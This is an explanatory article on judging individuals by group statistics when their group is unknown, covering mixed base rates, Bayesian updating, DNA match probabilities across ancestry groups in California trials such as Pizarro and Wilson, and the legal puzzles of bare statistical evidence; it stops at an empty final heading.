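# Judging a person by group statistics when their group is unknown

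## What does it mean to judge a person by group figures when their group is unknown?

Judging a person by group statistics means estimating something about an individual from how common it is in that person's group. Insurers do it when they price a policy by the driver's age, and doctors do it when they tell a patient her risk of a disease. Usually the person's group is known, but sometimes it isn't. A forensic laboratory may have reliable figures for how common a bloodstain's genetic profile is in several populations but not know which population the person who left it came from. A lender may have an applicant's name and address but no record of her race. Probability theory has a standard way to combine the figures for the possible groups. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what a court or a company may do with the result.

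Blood types are a convenient first example because they raise few moral issues. The American Red Cross, in *Blood Types*, reports that about 45% of Caucasians, 51% of African-Americans and 57% of Hispanics have type O blood. Each of these percentages is a *base rate*, the share of a group that has a given trait or outcome. The *reference class* is the group whose base rate someone uses to judge an individual. Suppose a hospital patient's blood has not been typed and his record is incomplete. The staff think it 60% likely that he is Hispanic and 40% likely that he is white. These are his *membership probabilities*, the chances, given the evidence, that he belongs to each group. The *mixed rate* is the average of the groups' base rates, each weighted by the person's membership probability. For this patient it is 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.45, or about 52%. No hospital would rely on that figure to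 transfuse him, since a quick test can determine his type, but it is useful for planning how much blood to stock.

### Where the mixed rate comes from

The rule behind the mixed rate is the law of total probability. If everyone belongs to group A or group B, the chance that a person has a trait T is the chance that he is in A and has it, plus the chance that he is in B and has it. The chance of being in A and having the trait is the chance of being in A multiplied by the share of A's members who have it. So

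P(T) = P(A) × P(T | A) + P(B) × P(T | B)

where the upright bar means "given". More groups add more terms.

The sum is correct only if the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone. Real categories often don't meet these conditions. A person can be both Hispanic and white, and many people fit no category. Allen, Bakhtary and colleagues (2026), in *ABO and RhD blood group antigen frequencies in patients and blood donors*, found that more than a quarter of patients at five University of California medical centres had "Other" as their race or had none on record.

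The clues to a person's group must also be related to the trait only through the group. An address may make it more likely that a borrower belongs to an ethnic minority, but it may also indicate her income. Members of that minority who live at such addresses will then default at a different rate from the minority as a whole, so the base rate for the whole group is the wrong number to put into the formula.

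Someone who doesn't know a patient's group can still use an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the hospital's patients. Counting all the patients together gives the same figure without calculating it group by group. Among the 467,748 patients Allen and colleagues studied, 46.2% had type O blood. They favour reporting such overall figures, partly because rates broken down by race can mislead about the population a hospital serves.

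### The unlabelled coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) imagines people who each hold a coin and stand in one of two rooms. In his main example, which he uses to argue about which statistical tests a fair prediction must pass, every coin is labeled with its chance of landing heads. In a footnote he removes the labels, so only the room gives a clue to a person's coin. Everyone in room A holds a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads, and everyone in room B holds one with a 0.3 chance.

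Now go a step beyond Hedden's footnote and suppose that nobody has recorded the room of one particular person. The evidence puts her in room A with probability 0.7 and in room B with probability 0.3. The mixed rate for her coin is

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.07 + 0.09 = 0.16.

This is an odd number, because nobody in either room holds a 0.16 coin. It is wrong about her whichever room she is in.

The 16% figure is still the right number to bet with. Suppose a seller offers a ticket that pays $1 if the buyer's coin lands heads, and sells one to each of 1,000 people about whom the evidence is the same. About 700 of them are in room A, where 70 will toss heads, and the other 300 are in room B, where 90 will. The seller will pay out $160, so the break-even price is 16 cents. A seller who treated everyone as being in the likelier room would charge 10 cents and lose $60. In *A Unifying Perspective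 on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) takes the purpose of probabilities to be predicting such totals. Good probabilities add up to the number of events that will occur in a set of cases, without indicating which ones. He also shows that the totals guide decisions well only if all the cases carry equal stakes, or if the predictions add up correctly within each set of cases with equal stakes.

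In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) reaches the same conclusion without a long run of bets. Suppose an expert began with the same opinions as the bettor and has since looked into the rooms. She will put the chance of heads at 0.1 or 0.3, but the bettor does not know which. His expected value for her answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3, which is 0.16 again. Dawid shows that, in general, a person's own probability must equal what he expects a better-informed expert of this kind to report, so merely knowing that such an expert exists gives him no reason to change his odds.

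The seller loses money if every customer knows which room each person is in. They will buy tickets on people in room B and leave the rest, so the seller takes $48 for 300 tickets and pays out $90. The figure of 0.16 was correct for the whole thousand, but it is far too low for the 300 the customers picked.

Once the bettor learns the room, he should replace 0.16 with 0.1 or 0.3, depending on which room it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's requirement that a probability rest on a person's total evidence, which now includes the room. This can change the bettor's decisions. If he is offered tickets at 20 cents and has only the 0.16 figure, he should refuse them all. If he can see the rooms, he should buy the 300 tickets for room B and expect to make $30.

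Dawid would not draw a sharp line between 0.1 and 0.3 as the real chances and 0.16 as only a measure of ignorance, though Hedden does treat the biases of his coins as objective chances. Dawid points out that with enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the table, even a coin toss might be predictable, and its probability would become 0 or 1. On his account a risk is always relative to some body of information, and he says in a footnote that "there are no such things" as "objective" individual risks. Risks based on more information vary around the risk based on less, and their average equals it. He advises using the figure based on more information whenever it is available, and sees nothing to gain from speculating about it when it is not.

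All of this assumes the 0.7, and a mixed rate is only as reliable as the evidence about membership behind it. With no evidence about the room, one old rule is to treat the possibilities as equally likely, which gives a mixed rate of 0.2. But if a partition divides room A in two, making three spaces, the same rule gives about 0.17, even though the coins are the same. Critics of the rule prefer to give a range or no probability at all. Here the range would run from 0.1 to 0.3, since an average cannot fall outside the numbers that go into it.

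### Three different situations

Arguments about group figures often move between cases in which different things are missing.

A lender usually knows which group a loan applicant belongs to but not whether she will default. He may know, for instance, that she is self-employed and has had two earlier loans, and he knows what share of such borrowers default. There is only one base rate, so he does not need to average the rates of different groups. Many medical risks are of this kind. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid notes that the number apparently came from a testing company's figure of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in one of two genes. Jolie knew that she had the mutation but could not know whether she would develop the cancer.

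A laboratory can read the genetic profile from a bloodstain directly, but if it doesn't know the group of the person who left the stain, it doesn't know which population to use when estimating how rare the profile is. The National Academies' *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) therefore recommends one calculation for cases where that person's race is known and offers other formulas for cases where it is not.

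Even a written record may leave the group uncertain. Shraga, Yarnall and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating genetic ancestry and self-reported ethnicity in the context of carrier screening*, compared the ethnicities that patients ticked on a form with those they gave a genetic counsellor. Of the patients who told the counsellor about Mediterranean ancestry, only 30.3% had ticked it on the form. The researchers also estimated what share of each patient's genome came from each part of the world. Patients who had ticked only "African" had on average 79.3% African ancestry, with individual estimates from 1.5% to 99%. An estimate of 60% African ancestry describes a person's descent, but it is easy to mistake for a 60% chance that she is African. Further evidence could move such a chance to 0 or 100%, but it would not do the same to her share of African ancestry.

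In the last situation, a person's groups are all known but have different rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that an insurer who asks only for a client's age will compute a different risk from an insurer who treats the same client as a representative of all men. In the Californian blood data, type O makes up 51.9% of patients under 18 and 44.2% of patients at the San Francisco hospital, so a child treated there has two correct base rates. The mixed rate does not settle which to use, because the child is in both groups and the law of total probability requires groups that do not overlap. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such rates the reference class problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that much writing on fair algorithms overlooks it by assuming that a fact about one chosen group applies to each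 of its members.

### How evidence changes a membership probability

When a person's group is unknown, new evidence can make one group more likely than another, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its simplest form, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the person belongs to one group, divided by its probability if they belong to the other. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

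Suppose the woman whose room nobody recorded tosses her coin once and it lands heads. Heads has a chance of 0.3 in room B and 0.1 in room A, so the likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of room B. The odds on room B therefore rise from 3:7 to 9:7, which is a probability of 9/16, or about 56%. The earlier count of 1,000 people gives the same result, since 90 of the 160 heads came from room B. The mixed rate for her next toss rises from 0.16 to about 0.21.

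The likelihood ratio must be multiplied by the prior odds to get the final odds. A common mistake is to skip this step and take a ratio of 3 to mean that room B is 75% likely, even though most people in her position start out in room A. The same mistake leads to larger errors with DNA matches, where the ratios are far larger. Many likelihood ratios are small. Type O blood is about 1.3 times (57/45) as probable from a Hispanic donor as from a white one, which would hardly change anyone's opinion about who left a stain. DNA is much more informative. Brenner (1997), in *Probable Race of a Stain Donor*, judged that it can usually separate white from African-American donors with confidence, though white and Hispanic donors are harder to tell apart.

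### Accuracy, belief and fairness

People may object to a figure like 0.16 for different reasons. They may think the number is wrong. They may accept the number but deny that it justifies any belief about this person. Or they may accept both the number and the belief but still think it unfair to act on them.

The number is accurate if it matches the results over many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a tool that labels people as likely to reoffend, meaning that 0.7 of those with the label will. The tool can be accurate if seven in ten do, even if a particular person with the label does not reoffend. So a single coin toss can neither confirm nor refute 0.16. An accurate forecast can also be of little use. Dawid describes a forecaster who says "50%" every evening in a place where it rains on half the days. Over the year his forecasts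 match the weather, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, giving all thousand people 0.16 and giving each person the rate for her own room both predict 160 heads, but only the room rates distinguish the people who differ.

A high probability may also not be enough to justify a belief about her. If her chance of heads is 0.16, her chance of tails is 0.84, well above the 50% threshold that lawyers typically read into the civil standard of proof. Yet no one has looked at her coin, and the same 0.84 applies to the 160 people in her position whose coins will land heads. A higher probability does not obviously solve this problem. If the coins in the two rooms had chances of 0.001 and 0.003, tails would be more than 99.8% likely, and it would still be strange to claim to know how her toss came out. Some philosophers conclude that belief requires evidence connected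 to the particular person, however high the probability. Others think that a high enough probability is all anyone ever has to support a belief.

Fairness depends on what happens to people because of the figure. Hedden distinguishes predictions from the decisions people base on them, since a perfectly fair prediction can serve an unjust purpose. The harm from an error also depends on how the prediction is used. A false alarm about reoffending may keep someone in jail, or it may bring him an offer of help he did not need. Burri (2022) goes further and argues that principles about when it is permissible to impose a risk on someone should not mention quantified individual risks at all, partly because the available estimates are unlikely to fit that person's situation.

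The coins show why a correct figure leaves the fairness question open. Suppose that heads is an accident costing an insurer $1,000, and that the insurer doesn't know who is in which room, so it charges everyone $160. The premiums match the expected claims. But a person in room A can complain that he is paying $60 towards other people's accidents, while someone in room B gets $300 worth of cover for $160. If the insurer asks for the room and charges $100 and $300, people in room B can complain that they pay three times as much because of the room they are in. Hedden saw the same conflict in his unlabelled coins, where no score can match the true rate in each room and also ignore which room a person is in. He would rather let the score depend on the room, but he grants that rooms are an easy case, since race and gender, unlike rooms, have a history of oppression behind them and influence how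 people behave.

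## What does a DNA match prove when nobody knows the culprit's ancestry?

In a criminal trial, the defendant's ancestry is usually known, but nobody knows the ancestry of whoever left the blood or semen at the scene. Laboratories calculate how rare a genetic profile is separately for each population group, and the results can differ greatly between groups. From 1992 to 2006, California courts debated which groups' figures a jury may hear.

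### How a laboratory estimates rarity

A DNA profile records which variants (alleles) a person carries at certain places (loci) on the chromosomes. Everyone inherits two alleles at each locus, one from each parent. If a suspect's profile differs from that of a stain, he did not leave the stain. If the profiles match, the law professor David Kaye lists four possible explanations in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (2025): the suspect left the stain, the laboratory made a mistake, a close relative left it, or an unrelated person with the same profile left it. The *random match probability* is the chance that an unrelated person who did not leave the stain would match it by coincidence, so even a tiny figure does not rule out that a tube was mislabelled or that the suspect's brother left the stain.

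Most profiles are far too rare to turn up in a database of a few hundred people, so analysts estimate how common a profile is by multiplying the frequencies of its alleles. In an example from the 1996 National Academies committee, allele A1 makes up 1/10 of the alleles at one locus, so 1 person in 100 (1/10 × 1/10) inherits it from both parents. At a second locus, alleles B1 and B2 make up 1/15 and 1/40. Either parent can supply either allele, so 1 person in 300 (2 × 1/15 × 1/40) has the pair. Only 1 person in 30,000 has both combinations. Five highly variable loci can bring the figure down to 1 in 2 billion. The committee thought such estimates were accurate to within a factor of about ten in either direction.

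Allele frequencies differ between populations because groups that stay separate long enough drift apart by chance and acquire different mutations. The differences are modest, and the committee noted that people within one population vary more than the populations do, but small differences compound when multiplied across a DNA profile. Brenner analysed the DNA of a serial rapist in the St. Louis area and found that each of eleven measurements was, on average, 1.41 times as common among white people as among Black people, which made the whole profile 45 times as common.

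### Whose ancestry matters

If the defendant left the stain, it is certain to show his known DNA profile, barring laboratory error. If he did not, the probability that it shows that profile depends on how common the profile is among the other people who might have left it. Those people are the reference class, whatever the defendant's own ancestry.

The trial of Michael Pizarro shows how easily people overlook this. In 1990 a Madera County jury convicted him of murder and rape after an FBI scientist testified that about 1 in 250,000 Hispanics and 1 in 10 million Caucasians would have a profile like the one from the crime. He gave both figures because Pizarro was half Hispanic and half Caucasian. Among 30 million people, the first rate would produce about 120 matches and the second 3.

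The California Court of Appeal sent the case back in 1992 and reversed the conviction in *P. v. Pizarro* (2003). Under California's evidence rules, when evidence is relevant only if some other fact is true, the side offering it must first produce enough proof for a jury to find that "preliminary fact" more likely than not. The judges reasoned that the profile's frequency among Hispanics matters only if the culprit was Hispanic. The prosecution therefore had to show that he was, and it could not rely on Pizarro's own ethnicity to do so. That would be circular: the culprit is Hispanic because the defendant is, and the defendant is probably the culprit because so few Hispanics match. The judges compared this to a police artist who sketches the defendant and then offers the sketch as proof that the defendant looks like the criminal.

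The FBI made the same mistake in reading the DNA. At one locus the stain mixed the victim's DNA with the attacker's, and the analysts used Pizarro's profile to work out which alleles were the attacker's. Documents the state offered on appeal suggested that without this locus the figure for Hispanics would have been about 1 in 2,500.

The judges' reasoning was sound up to this point, but they also held that reporting figures for several groups is no better. They argued that if the culprit is Asian, it does not matter how many Hispanics, Caucasians or Black people share his profile, so each of those figures lacks a foundation.

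The same court applied this rule to Patrick Prince in 2005, with odd results (Kaye, 2008, *DNA Probabilities in People v. Prince*). Prince's DNA matched traces on a mask that two victims said their attacker had worn. A criminalist testified that the match was 1.9 trillion times more likely if Prince had left the DNA than if an unrelated Caucasian had. The figure was 2.6 trillion for an unrelated Hispanic and 9.1 trillion for an unrelated African-American. No witness had described the attacker's ancestry. But Prince owned a ski mask and a flashlight with a coloured lens, as the attacker did. The judges concluded that he was probably the attacker and, since he was Caucasian, that the attacker was probably Caucasian. They therefore ruled the Caucasian figure admissible and excused the other two as harmless mistakes.

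Kaye objects that the statistic is meant to test whether somebody else left the DNA. Evidence that implicates only Prince, such as a ski mask and a flashlight with coloured lenses, gives no clue to that other person's ancestry unless Caucasians are more likely than others to own such things. Almost every prosecution has some evidence besides the DNA, so the rule would nearly always let in the figure for the defendant's own group, which the judges in Pizarro's case had set out to prevent.

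### Why figures for several groups are relevant

Kaye's own argument starts from the likelihood ratio. Let E be the finding that the defendant's DNA matches, D the hypothesis that he is the source, and I the hypothesis that someone else is. The match is evidence for D if

P(E | D) / P(E | I)

is greater than 1.

He then imagines that a masked man murders a student in her dormitory at two in the morning. Nobody can get in between midnight and six, and cameras show that nobody entered or left. The police find the mask in the hallway, recover saliva from it and test everyone in the building. Only one person matches. Barring error or fraud, the DNA on the mask is his, and nobody needs to know anyone's ancestry or how common the profile is. The top of the ratio is close to 1 and the bottom is 0, because if another resident were the source, that resident would have matched too.

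Now suppose the police tested this man first, got a match and stopped. If he is the source, a match is certain, so the top of the ratio is 1. If he is not, the probability that he matches by chance is f, the frequency of the profile among the possible sources. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/f. If one person in a million has the profile, the match is a million times more probable if he is the source than if he isn't.

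The difficulty is that the laboratory has frequencies for separate groups and does not know f. In Kaye's dormitory, half the residents are Caucasian, an eighth Hispanic, an eighth African-American and a quarter of other ancestry. In general, if group j makes up a share p_j of the possible sources and the profile has frequency f_j in that group, then

f = Σ p_j f_j

where Σ means adding up the products for all the groups. This is the mixed rate again. Each weight is the probability that the unknown source, not the defendant, belongs to the group.

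f is an average of the group frequencies, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If a profile is very rare in every group, it is very rare among the possible sources, whatever their mix of groups and whichever group the real source came from. The jury can therefore use the figures without proof of the source's ancestry as a preliminary fact.

The laboratory may not have figures for every group. In the dormitory, the three known groups cover only three quarters of the residents, and the limits on f no longer strictly hold. But the remaining quarter would have to be very unusual to make much difference. If the profile occurs in 1 in a million people in each known group, it would have to occur in about 1 in 250 of the others to reach 1 in 1,000 overall. Kaye makes a similar check for Kern County, where Prince's trial took place and where the three groups made up about 94% of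 the population. Even if the profile were a thousand times as common among the other 6% as among Caucasians, its frequency in the county would be only about 1 in 31 billion. (Kaye prints 3 in 100 million, because his table treats the trillions in the testimony as billions.)

### When the mix matters

The limits on f are less useful when the group figures are far apart. Suppose that a laboratory can read only one marker, which 1 in 10 people in group A carry and 1 in 1,000 in group B. If half the possible sources belong to each group, the frequency is

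0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0505

or about 1 in 20. Other splits give quite different answers.

| Share of possible sources in group A | Frequency of the marker | Likelihood ratio for a match |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 11 | 11 |
| 50% | 1 in 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 1 in 92 | 92 |
| 1% | 1 in 500 | 500 |
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

If 1 in 10 people in group A carry a marker and 1 in 1,000 in the other group do, group A accounts for about half of the carriers even when it makes up only 1% of the possible sources. When the possible sources are split evenly between the groups, the marker's overall frequency is the average of the two frequencies, about 1 in 20. Averaging the 10 and the 1,000 instead gives 1 in 505, which makes the match look 25 times stronger than it is.

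The National Academies committee used the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for treating the likelihood ratio as the final odds. Suppose the ratio is 20 and the defendant was one of 1,000 equally likely people. The odds that he left the stain go from 1:999 to 20:999, which is a probability of about 2%. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the probability rises to about 95%. The committee also described a defendant's fallacy, which is to conclude that because about 50 of the 1,000 people would carry the marker, he has one chance in 50 of being the source. That is wrong if there is other evidence against him but not against them. With a likelihood ratio of a billion, odds of 1:999 become about a million to one, so the starting odds hardly matter.

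### Ceilings, group figures and the correction for subgroups

In the early 1990s some scientists questioned even the figures for large groups, because subgroups within them might have different allele frequencies. In 1992 a National Research Council committee proposed a compromise called the ceiling principle. Laboratories were to sample 100 people from each of 15 to 20 populations and use each allele's highest frequency in any of them, or 5% if that was higher. Nobody gathered the data, and many laboratories used an interim version, which took the highest frequency among at least three major racial groups, with a minimum of 10%. Under that minimum, the calculated frequency of a pair of different alleles at one locus can never fall below 1 in 50, or below 1 in 6.25 million for four such loci.

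The ceiling methods give the same result whatever anyone's ancestry is, because they use an imaginary population in which each allele is as common as in the group where it is most common. The 1996 committee thought this too inflexible, since it ignores well-established differences between groups, and concluded that laboratories needed neither version of the method.

In its own, simpler recommendation 4.1, the committee advised laboratories to use the database for the race of the person who left the sample, if they know it. If they don't, they should make a calculation for every racial group to which possible suspects belong. For a source from a tribe without adequate data, the committee recommended using several closely related groups.

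The committee dealt with subgroups through a correction, usually written θ or FST, which measures how much more alike members of the same subgroup are than people in the wider population. Suppose that the suspect and the real source may come from the same subgroup. At a locus where the profile has two different alleles with frequencies p₁ and p₂, the uncorrected match probability is 2p₁p₂. The corrected one is

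2 × [θ + (1 − θ)p₁] × [θ + (1 − θ)p₂] / [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)]

With allele frequencies of 1/10 and 1/25, the uncorrected match probability is 0.008. It rises to 0.0105 with a θ of 0.01, which the committee thought suitable for most of the United States, and to 0.016 with a θ of 0.03, for small and isolated communities. In the committee's five-locus example, a θ of 0.03 raises the probability from 1 in 2 billion to about 1 in 600 million.

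A poor choice of database can make a profile look rarer than it is. *Population Genetic Data for 23 STR Loci of the Pech Ethnic Group* describes a simulated profile typical of the Pech of Honduras. Its estimated frequency is 1 in 650 trillion using Pech data, but 14 times lower using a generic Hispanic database. No jury would care about the difference when both frequencies are so low, but it could matter for a profile with few readable loci.

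### The Supreme Court's answer

In April 2000 someone strangled a 13-year-old girl in her home in Vacaville, California. Blood on her jeans matched William Wilson's DNA profile, and blood on his trousers matched hers. At his trial a state criminalist said that his profile would occur in 1 in 96 billion Caucasians, 1 in 180 billion Hispanics and 1 in 340 billion African-Americans. She gave all three figures because nobody knew the culprit's ancestry, not because witnesses had described Wilson as a light-skinned Black man. Wilson argued that the jury should have heard none of the figures without independent evidence of the culprit's ancestry.

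The Supreme Court of California rejected that argument in *People v. Wilson* (2006) and upheld his conviction. The court agreed with the Pizarro judges that a prosecutor should not offer the figure for the defendant's group alone, but it disapproved the rest of their rule, which required a preliminary fact for each figure. Evidence is relevant in California if it has any tendency to prove a disputed fact. Knowing that the profile is rare in large parts of the population helps a jury judge whether another person could have left the blood.

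The Pizarro judges had also worried that jurors would focus on the most damaging number in a range. The Supreme Court saw no reason to assume they would, and thought it would hardly matter in Wilson's case. Any mix of the three groups gives a frequency between 1 in 96 billion and 1 in 340 billion, and an equal mix gives about 1 in 159 billion. By the National Academies committee's method, the chance that any unrelated person among 7 billion shares the profile is at most about 7% at the highest frequency and 2% at the lowest. The worry was more serious in Pizarro's own trial, where one figure was 40 times the other and many people could have matched at the higher rate.

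The Pizarro judges suggested that if there is some evidence of the culprit's ancestry, prosecutors could establish the most likely group and report only that group's figure. The Supreme Court of California replied that a jury might think it 51% likely that the culprit was Caucasian, and would then know nothing about the other 49%. With the marker in the table above, if 51% of the possible sources belong to group B and the jury hears only B's figure, it will think that 1 in 1,000 people match, when the right figure is still about 1 in 20.

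The court also borrowed an example from an earlier article by Kaye. A victim says that her attacker was Asian, but she may be wrong, and the Asian defendant suggests that the attacker was Hispanic. If no Hispanic has the profile, the attacker was not Hispanic. If every Hispanic has it, the match is much weaker evidence than the Asian figure implies. The jury needs the Hispanic figure in either case. Taken to its limit, the Pizarro rule would also exclude the Asian figure, since Asians include Chinese, Japanese, Koreans and many others.

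Wilson's fallback argument was that the three figures left out Asians, Pacific Islanders and Native Americans, many of whom lived near Vacaville. The court held that a range does not have to cover every group to be relevant. A defendant who thinks the profile is common in some other group can question the expert or present his own evidence.

### Naming races in front of a jury

The Pizarro judges' remaining objection was that any mention of ethnicity would make jurors think about the race of the only suspect before them. In Prince they called the assumption that culprit and defendant share a race a "very insidious" kind of racial profiling. The Supreme Court accepted this danger when jurors hear only about the defendant's group, but thought that giving figures for several groups draws attention away from him. Kaye agrees that figures for several groups should discourage jurors from assuming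 that the culprit resembles the defendant. He adds that the police had not singled out either Pizarro or Prince because of race.

There is little evidence about how jurors use these figures. The 1996 committee asked for behavioural research on how people misread DNA statistics. Kaye's 2025 guide quotes researchers who say it is still unclear whether jurors understand random match probabilities.

Some critics worry more broadly that reporting DNA figures by race encourages people to see racial categories as biological facts instead of social ones. The Pizarro judges also questioned the categories, asking whether a person goes into the Hispanic database because of appearance, surname or self-description. They suggested two ways of leaving the labels out, and the Supreme Court said either might be acceptable in a suitable case but prosecutors did not have to use either.

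One option is to report only the highest group frequency, without naming the group. If the laboratory has checked every relevant group, this never overstates the evidence, because the frequency among all possible sources cannot exceed the highest group frequency. But it can greatly understate the evidence. If only 1% of the possible sources belong to group A, the jury would hear that 1 in 10 people carry the marker when the true figure is 1 in 500. Kaye sees no reason for the law to insist on the most cautious estimate over the most accurate, because proof beyond reasonable doubt applies to the whole case, not to each piece of evidence.

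The Pizarro judges also suggested using a single frequency from a general database. That frequency equals f only if the database mixes the groups in the same proportions as the possible sources. In 2000, Hispanics were 12.5% of Americans but 38.4% of the people of Kern County, so a national average could be a poor guide there for a marker whose frequency varied a lot between groups.

### Current laboratory practice

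American laboratories now commonly give separate figures for several large groups when nobody knows the source's race. Kaye gives the example of a woman abducted from a rest stop on an interstate highway, where her attacker could have been almost anyone. If a victim is sure that her attacker looked Hispanic and spoke with a Spanish accent, the expert may report only the Hispanic figure. But she may be mistaken, or he may have mixed ancestry, and Kaye sees a case for giving several figures even then. The FBI's database covers eleven populations, including Apaches, Navajos, Jamaicans and Filipinos. Laboratories in the United Kingdom customarily report no figure smaller than 1 in 1 billion, and the country's forensic science regulator recommends a θ of 0.03.

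Steele and Balding (2014), in *Choice of population database for forensic DNA profile analysis*, propose a single calculation with the database that best fits the suspect, which looks like the error in Pizarro's trial. They agree that the ideal is an average over the possible ancestries of the real source, weighted by plausibility. But an analyst could consider any number of populations, and samples that mix several people's DNA greatly increase the number of calculations. Their shortcut usually favours the suspect, because a profile he is known to have tends to be more common in his own population than elsewhere. They also add a θ of 0.03 to make the figure more cautious.

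In all but two of 50,000 simulated single-person DNA profiles from five British databases, the shortcut gave a weaker case against the suspect than any of the other four databases did. On average, it roughly halved the likelihood ratio at each locus compared with the most favourable of those four, a reduction by a factor of about 60,000 over 16 loci.

The real cases show why the correction is needed. Wilson's profile was rarer among African-Americans than in the other two groups, so without a correction, the figure for the group he appeared to belong to would have been the most damaging to him. The California ruling would seem to stop a prosecutor from offering Steele and Balding's figure by itself, even though calculating that figure does not require assuming that the culprit shares the defendant's race. The size of the correction hardly matters for a complete profile from one person, according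 to *Worldwide FST Estimates Relative to Five Continental-Scale Populations*, but it can matter a great deal for mixtures and very small samples.

### Estimating ancestry from the sample itself

The stain may also contain clues to the donor's group. Brenner imagines a profile that occurs in 1 in 5,000 people in group A and 1 in 50,000 in group B, with a million possible donors in each group. About 200 people in A and 20 in B would match, so the odds are 10 to 1 that the donor belongs to A.

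The St. Louis rapist had disguised himself so well that his victims could not be sure of his race. The local population was about half Black and half white, and his profile was 45 times as common among white people as among Black people, so the odds were 45 to 1 that he was white, a probability of about 98%. If nine in ten possible sources had been Black, the probability would have been only 83%. In Brenner's simulations, about half of the comparisons between Black and white donors distinguished the two groups as well as this one did. The rapist's profile was only 1.33 times as common among white people as among Hispanics, which is too small a difference to show whether he was white or Hispanic.

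By this reasoning, the FBI's figures in Pizarro's case were evidence about the attacker's ancestry, because they implied that his profile was 40 times as common among Hispanics as among Caucasians. A pattern can be much more common in one group without being exclusive to it, so this reasoning holds even though the judges remarked in 1992 that nothing in the record showed such patterns to be specific to one race. The evidence was shaky here, however, because the figures depended on the locus that the analysts had read with the help of Pizarro's own profile.

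An analyst should not use the matching profile both to calculate f and to choose the database. If groups A and B start out equally likely, the marker that 1 in 10 people carry in A and 1 in 1,000 carry in B makes A 100 times more likely than B. Putting those new weights into the formula for f would count the marker twice and give about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 20. Markers that play no part in the match can properly change the weights.

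Ancestry estimates are most useful to the police when they have no suspect. Many crime-scene profiles match nobody in the police databases, as *Forensic genetics through the lens of Lewontin* explains, so investigators look for leads in the DNA itself. The estimates become unreliable when used to separate neighbouring peoples. *Genetic relationships of European, Mediterranean, and SW Asian populations* compared two Kurdish people with 164 reference populations on 55 markers chosen to reveal ancestry. One person's DNA fitted an Iranian population best, and the Kurds ranked sixth.

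## Can a court find someone liable on group figures alone?

Real trials almost always involve some evidence besides a group figure, but since the 1970s lawyers and philosophers have argued about imaginary trials in which a group figure is the only evidence against the defendant.

### The prisoners, the gatecrashers and the Blue Bus

The law professor Charles Nesson devised the best-known criminal example. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the only guard. One prisoner takes no part, and nobody can tell who he was. If prosecutors charge Hank, who was in the yard, the probability that he is guilty is 99%. (Nesson's own version had a 4% risk of error, according to Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*; later writers changed the numbers.)

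In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who climbed the fence. *The Specific Evidence Rule* (Kotsoglou 2022) explains that the probability that any given spectator did not pay is 0.501, just enough for a civil claim. But if the organisers can win against one spectator, they can win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid. *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) points out that raising the threshold does not solve the problem. With a threshold of 99%, a crowd of 1,000 with 999 gatecrashers is enough to convict anyone in it, and a large enough crowd with one paying spectator can meet any threshold short of certainty.

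The Blue Bus case is based on a real lawsuit, *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). A woman in Massachusetts said that a negligently driven bus had harmed her on Main Street, where the defendant had the only franchise for a bus line. The court rejected her claim, though it remarked that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured it somewhat. In the imaginary version, a bus negligently injures a pedestrian who cannot identify it, and the Blue Bus Company runs most of the buses on the route. Its share is 65% in Ross's *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* and 80% in a version quoted in *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015). A civil plaintiff normally has to show only that her claim is more likely true than false, yet most people who write about the Blue Bus think the pedestrian should lose.

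In these cases, the court knows which large group the defendant belongs to. Hank was in the yard, so there is only one base rate, 99%. The court does not know whether he is one of the 99 attackers or the man who held back, just as a lender may know a borrower's group but not whether she will default.

The yard figure is *bare statistical evidence*, which measures only how common something is in a group the person belongs to. *Individualised evidence* is connected to the particular person or event. Suppose a witness who is right 95% of the time testifies that she saw Hank attack the guard. Most people would accept a conviction based on her testimony, even though she is wrong one time in 20 and the yard figure is wrong about only one prisoner in 100.

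If the jurors also know the yard figure, the odds of Hank's guilt start at 99 to 1. The witness is 19 times as likely to accuse him if he is guilty as if he is innocent (95/5), so her testimony raises the odds to 1,881 to 1, a probability of more than 99.9%. The probability is 95% only if the odds were even before she spoke, perhaps because nobody knows how many prisoners joined in. In that case the puzzle remains, since people would convict at 95% on her word but not at 99% on the yard figure.

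Her testimony also has a statistical side. As Ross notes, one can estimate a witness's chance of error from the record of similar witnesses. Shaviro considers whether the yard figure differs only in making the risk of error visible. He doubts that visibility alone could support a strong moral distinction, though he takes the intuition behind it seriously.

Courts have mostly agreed with the intuition that group figures alone are not enough. Kotsoglou describes the *Shonubi* drug litigation, in which a federal appeals court insisted on "specific evidence" and the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, complied while objecting that the requirement had no legal basis. One exception is *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), in which a Michigan appeals court held Hertz liable for damage done by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

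### What mock jurors do with an 80% chance

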